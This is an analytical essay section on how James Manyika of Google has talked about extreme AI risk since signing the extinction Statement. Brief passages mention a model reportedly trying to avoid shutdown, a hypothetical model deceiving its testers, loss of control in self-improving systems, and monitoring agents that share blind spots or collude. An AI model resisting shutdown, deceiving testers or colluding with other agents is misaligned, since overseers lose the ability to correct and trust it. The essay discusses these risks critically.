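Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, said that Google's products, including its chatbot Bard, were "already causing harm". She complained that big technology companies were calling for regulation while quickly shipping products "with little to no oversight". De Vynck gave the example of Washington Post reporters finding that several chatbots, including Bard, suggested dangerously low-calorie diets, cigarettes and tapeworms as ways to lose weight.

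Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had recently been a visiting researcher at Google, asked what "bold and responsible" meant. "It just sounds like a slogan," she said. Margaret Mitchell said that Google had "lost a lot of the benefit of the doubt". The company had fired her and Timnit Gebru after they worked on a paper arguing that its AI could pick up racism and sexism from its training data.

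Manyika told De Vynck that AI was an "amazing, powerful, transformational technology" but that "bad things could happen". Futurism, a technology news site, criticized that last phrase in a follow-up article as a meaningless position that left almost any outcome open. That is a fair criticism of the phrase alone, but he was more specific elsewhere in the interview, though about oppression and not extinction. He had grown up in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, under a white government that brutally repressed the black majority, and he said of facial recognition, "Think of what they could have done with that."

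Accused of haste, he denied that being bold meant hurrying and insisted that Google released products only when they were ready. As evidence, he cited the company's decision to launch Bard on an older model, which it had trained and adjusted for longer, instead of a more powerful but unproven one.

This answers part of Kneese's complaint. If Google was willing to launch a weaker chatbot than it could have, it was not simply releasing whatever it had as fast as possible. Holding back an unproven model is also a sensible precaution for anyone who worries about what more capable systems might do. But this doesn't show that Google took enough care. An older model can still give harmful advice, such as recommending tapeworms. Google had hurried Bard out in March, after ChatGPT's success, and within months people could use it in 40 languages and nearly every country not under US sanctions. The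 company still called it an "experiment", and it often made things up.

The same answer gives Johnson an example of what the slogan could mean in practice, but it does little to address Mitchell's concerns. Google had dismissed her and Gebru before Manyika arrived, but he now led its work on responsible AI, and the profile doesn't quote him on the firings. A company that has lost people's trust can't easily regain it by saying it tests its products, since outsiders have to take its word for the tests.

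Manyika's record is a better answer to the complaint that the Statement distracts from present harms than anything he told De Vynck. He talked about those harms far more than about extinction, both before and after he signed. He offered no defence against the suspicion of regulatory capture, and he did not explain why someone who thinks AI might end humanity should help a company build it, unless "ready for the real world" is meant to cover that danger too. De Vynck mentions the signature early in the profile but gives no reason for it, and Manyika does not seem to have given one in any other interview or article.

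## What Manyika has said and done since

Since signing the Statement, Manyika has occasionally talked about extreme risks from AI, but far more often about its benefits, errors and misuse. He tends to describe the worst outcomes as "existential" or a matter of "control" rather than as extinction.

### The UN body and "missed use"

In 2023 Manyika became co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI, which had 39 members from 33 countries. His co-chair was Carme Artigas, a Spanish politician who had helped lead the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024.

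Manyika described the work that December in a talk at the London think tank Chatham House. He said the members had quickly agreed that AI governance should rest on human rights, international law and the public interest. They argued more about whether this required a new treaty or a new agency.

In discussing risks, Western members mostly talked about people misapplying AI or using it to do harm. Members from the Global South insisted on adding "missed use", meaning the harm people suffer when they go without AI that would have helped them. Manyika gave tuberculosis as an example. He said that in most of the Global South, 30% to 40% of people with the disease never get a diagnosis, and that Google had worked on an AI tool in Zambia and India that could diagnose it.

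He didn't mention extinction when he described these discussions, but missed use is relevant to extinction risk because it is one of the downsides of caution. If governments hold AI back to avoid a catastrophe, some people will die of diseases that AI would have detected. Tuberculosis, for example, kills more than a million people a year.

However, most of Manyika's examples of AI's benefits are specialised systems that don't require AGI, such as tuberculosis screening, flood forecasting and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A government could spread these tools as fast as possible and still be very cautious about more general systems. Missed use is therefore a much better argument for sharing existing AI than for hurrying towards AGI.

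Asked in 2026 whether global governance had advanced since the UN project, Manyika answered, "We haven't made much progress." That is discouraging coming from a signer of the Statement who had tried to get the world's governments to agree on something.

### His articles and talk from 2024

In January 2024, less than eight months after the Statement, Manyika wrote a short article for Fortune, *Google's SVP of research, technology and society* (Manyika, 2024). He cited estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $25 trillion to the world economy. The risks he listed were inaccuracy, bias, toxic output, misuse, misinformation and disruption to jobs. He thought misinformation was especially pressing because some 2.5 billion people were expected to vote that year. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. The article was too short to cover everything, but he was explaining what the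 world had to get right about AI, and he left out a problem he had recently called a global priority.

*Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment*, Manyika's essay for The Digitalist Papers, gives much more space to alignment. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger summarises it in detail. Manyika asked readers to suppose that AI had proved hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work out what must have gone right. He named five hard problems, the fifth being alignment with increasingly powerful systems, and gave markers of progress for each.

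The markers for alignment include ways to deal with deception and manipulation by capable AI systems, and tests for new capabilities before anyone achieves them. Manyika also wanted "pre-agreed protocols for the emergence of superintelligent capabilities", meaning abilities well beyond those of humans. For another of the five problems, he listed ways to detect and limit the use of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. These markers are far more specific than the Statement. For example, anyone can check whether governments and companies have agreed in advance whom a laboratory must tell about a superintelligent system and who may order it to stop.

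Starting from a happy 2050 has a drawback, though, because it assumes that humanity survives, and everything on the list then looks like one more ingredient of success. Manyika's markers also include a celebrated genre of AI-enabled art, and the world would not be much worse off without one. But people may not get a second try if a superintelligent system appears before anyone has agreed what to do about it. Manyika had stressed this kind of irreversibility in 2021, but the list in Wladawsky-Berger's summary does not separate recoverable failures from irreversible ones.

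At Chatham House, someone watching online asked Manyika whether he worried about keeping AI under control, citing headlines that a new OpenAI model had tried to avoid shutdown. He first discussed inaccurate output, misuse and the effects on work and education, then turned to "existential or control risks". He said he did not think AI was "anywhere close to anything like that", but that if there was "any tiny chance, you know, 0.0001%", people should be working on the problem now.

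The reasoning is nearly the same as in 2021, when he called these risks "non-zero", but he now gives a number, one in a million, which he clearly meant as an illustration and not an estimate. As an estimate, it would be a poor reason for a global priority. At those odds the expected deaths come to 8,000, fewer than tuberculosis causes in three days, and the tuberculosis tool would almost certainly be a better use of money than research to prevent extinction.

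He could defend the signature in other ways. He may think the real chance is much higher, or he may count the future generations who would never be born. At Chatham House he appealed to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof of it. That supports early research, but a strict version would also rule out companies building AGI while any chance of catastrophe remained, and Manyika evidently doesn't accept that version.

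### The bet on jobs

In May 2026 he gave a long interview to the journalist Casey Newton. Platformer's headline was "Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI and jobs". That bet is only about employment and does not mean that he has changed his mind about extinction.

Newton had asked about predictions from two rival executives. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thought all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted very high unemployment. Manyika replied that two years earlier some people had expected half of all jobs to vanish in two years. "Well, two years is up," he said, and he offered to bet against anybody making the same forecast for the next two years. At the end of the interview he was also happy to bet that AI would not automate away 10% of jobs within a year.

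His argument depends on the difference between a task and a job. At McKinsey he had found that machines could take over about half of the tasks people do at work but could fully automate only about 10% of occupations. AI can now do many more of those tasks, but Manyika said it could do 90% of the tasks in fewer than one occupation in ten, and that the remaining tasks slow the rest of the work. Suppose an insurance clerk has to read a file and then talk to the claimant. If AI reads the file in a second but can't handle the conversation, the conversation still limits how quickly the clerk can finish the claim.

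Manyika and Autor (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, had already argued that AI would not be good enough for widespread full automation in the coming decade, and that developers should design it to work with people instead of replacing them. (David Autor is a labour economist.)

Manyika has a good chance of winning his bet, but a win would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Employers are slow to reorganise their work, but that doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous system inside a laboratory, or from a few people who use AI to make a weapon. AI could also put millions of people out of work without threatening anyone's life. A bet on extinction itself would be hard to settle, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

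Manyika told Newton not to confuse the pace of the technology with the pace of its economic effects. As an AI researcher he expected extraordinary things very soon, but as a student of labour markets he kept telling himself to hang on. In June he told Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, an interview for Scientific American, that scientists could now condense hundreds of years of research into months or even days. Extinction risk depends mostly on the pace of the technology, so his reasons for calm about jobs don't apply to it.

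He also complained that people in AI were "scaring everybody" by talking about wiping out half of all jobs, a fear he called unfounded. Critics had said much the same about the Statement, but he doesn't discuss extinction in the published highlights.

Manyika told Newton that he finds himself describing AI's exciting possibilities to "doomers" and bringing up the risks with optimists. If so, his emphasis depends partly on his audience, and no single interview is a very good guide to what he thinks.

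### How close he now thinks AGI is

In 2021 Manyika thought AGI was further off than many people supposed. But in April 2025 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in the Noema essay *AI Is Evolving* that AI models were already broadly capable, with skill approaching and sometimes exceeding that of individual humans. In this sense, they thought, AGI "may already be here".

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Its directors are Manyika, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, all of whom signed the Statement. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), their launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

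AGI was possibly here in the 2025 essay and still on its way in the 2026 one because the two essays use different standards. Manyika and Agüera y Arcas had in mind a system that is good at a wide range of mental work, and such a system can still lack some ability that every human brain has. By either standard, Manyika now thinks AGI is much closer than he did in 2021.

This makes his position harder to maintain. Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that signers who thought the danger was near should stop building AI, and that those who thought it was distant should put other risks first. Manyika used to think the danger was distant, and as late as December 2024 he said that existential risks were nowhere close. He can no longer rely on AGI being far away, so he needs another reason for confidence, such as progress in alignment. AGI could still arrive without a catastrophe if people have learned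 to control it by then.

In the launch essay, the directors also listed cyberattacks and biological risks as current concerns, and added "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". A system that improves itself might become more capable faster than people can test it, and many of those who fear extinction expect a loss of control to cause it. Manyika put his name to the essay without an interviewer pressing him, which he had seldom done on this subject.

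The DeepMind Institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. As with the Statement, Manyika was warning about extreme risk under his own name, with colleagues, without committing Google to anything.

Manyika told Curi (2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*) that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody would use the technology. This is consistent with the Statement's call for a global priority. He also continued to make Google's case for AI's benefits. The day before the institute's launch, he published *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026). The following week, he told an audience why poorer countries were more hopeful about the technology (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*).

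### Many agents instead of one mind

Eight days after the launch, the institute published an essay he co-wrote about what AGI might look like. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may come from societies of agents (AI systems that act on people's behalf) that can do more together than any one model alone, rather than arriving as one general-purpose mind.

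The consultant Mark Neely quotes some of the details in *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026). What looks like a single agent is a collection of models, tools and stored memories that changes to suit the situation. Much of a network's intelligence would lie in the rules and procedures that connect its members, just as a good company can achieve more than its cleverest employee. A well-organised group of models can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter.

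Two of the three had made a similar case in March. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the old picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence was "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

If they are right, the danger may differ from the best-known stories of extinction by AI, in which one system surpasses everyone and takes over. With many agents, some can watch the others. Suppose each of three monitoring agents misses a dangerous action one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three may miss it nearly one time in ten, and the second and third monitors add almost nothing. Agents might also collude, or together cause a disaster that none of them intended,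 as frightened depositors can bring down a sound bank.

Networks would be harder to test, too. A laboratory can examine a model before releasing it, but it can't try every combination of models and tools that customers will later put together. This would make it harder to fulfill Manyika's hope, in the 2050 essay, that people would test for new capabilities before anyone achieved them. He also asked in that essay for research on how communities of agents interact, so he had evidently seen part of the problem. Neely proposes holding the designers of the whole arrangement responsible, with a named person in charge of each one. A regulator would then know whom to contact, but this wouldn't help after an irreversible catastrophe.

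Agüera y Arcas is a somewhat surprising co-author, since in 2023 he publicly objected to calling extinction from AI a "global priority". Manyika has now written at least two essays with him. The essay on agents is not good evidence that either man has changed his mind, because people who disagree about extinction can easily agree about agents, and the institute's directors said from the start that its contributors "will not always agree".

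### Capability and the management of risk

Manyika discussed existential risk again in an interview with Bloomberg, which Kanchwala (2026) reported on 5 October in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*. He said that "the dangers have always been real" and that any risk of "existential crises" had to be taken seriously. He also said, "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

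(Kanchwala also quotes him on jobs, in the same words he had used to Newton in May, so her article may combine several interviews.)

The remark about existential crises is close to what he had said in 2021 and 2024, and again he seems to have given no probability. The principle goes further than the Statement, which someone could sign while building AI as fast as they liked. If a lab found that its newest model could deceive its testers, and had no reliable way to detect the deception, Manyika's principle would presumably require the lab to hold back until it had one.

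To apply the principle, however, someone has to measure how capable the systems are and how well people can manage them, decide when the systems' capabilities have exceeded people's ability to manage them, and have the power to make a company wait. Kanchwala doesn't report whether Manyika thought the systems had already reached that point, or what he believed Google should do if they did.

According to Constantin, Legg had said something similar to the Financial Times in September. He also called Amodei's proposal to slow but not pause the release of the most advanced models "worth considering". Such a slowdown would fit Manyika's principle better than the six-month pause he had doubted in 2023, because its length could depend on how the safety work was going rather than on a fixed period.

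By his own argument from 2022, though, companies can't be relied on to slow down voluntarily, because competition gets in the way of safety. He does favour regulation. He said at Chatham House that AI was too important not to regulate and "too important not to regulate well", meaning that rules should deal with the dangers and make room for the benefits. A rule that made companies wait until they could manage a system's risks would sometimes have to put dealing with the dangers ahead of making room for the benefits, and he did not say there when it should.
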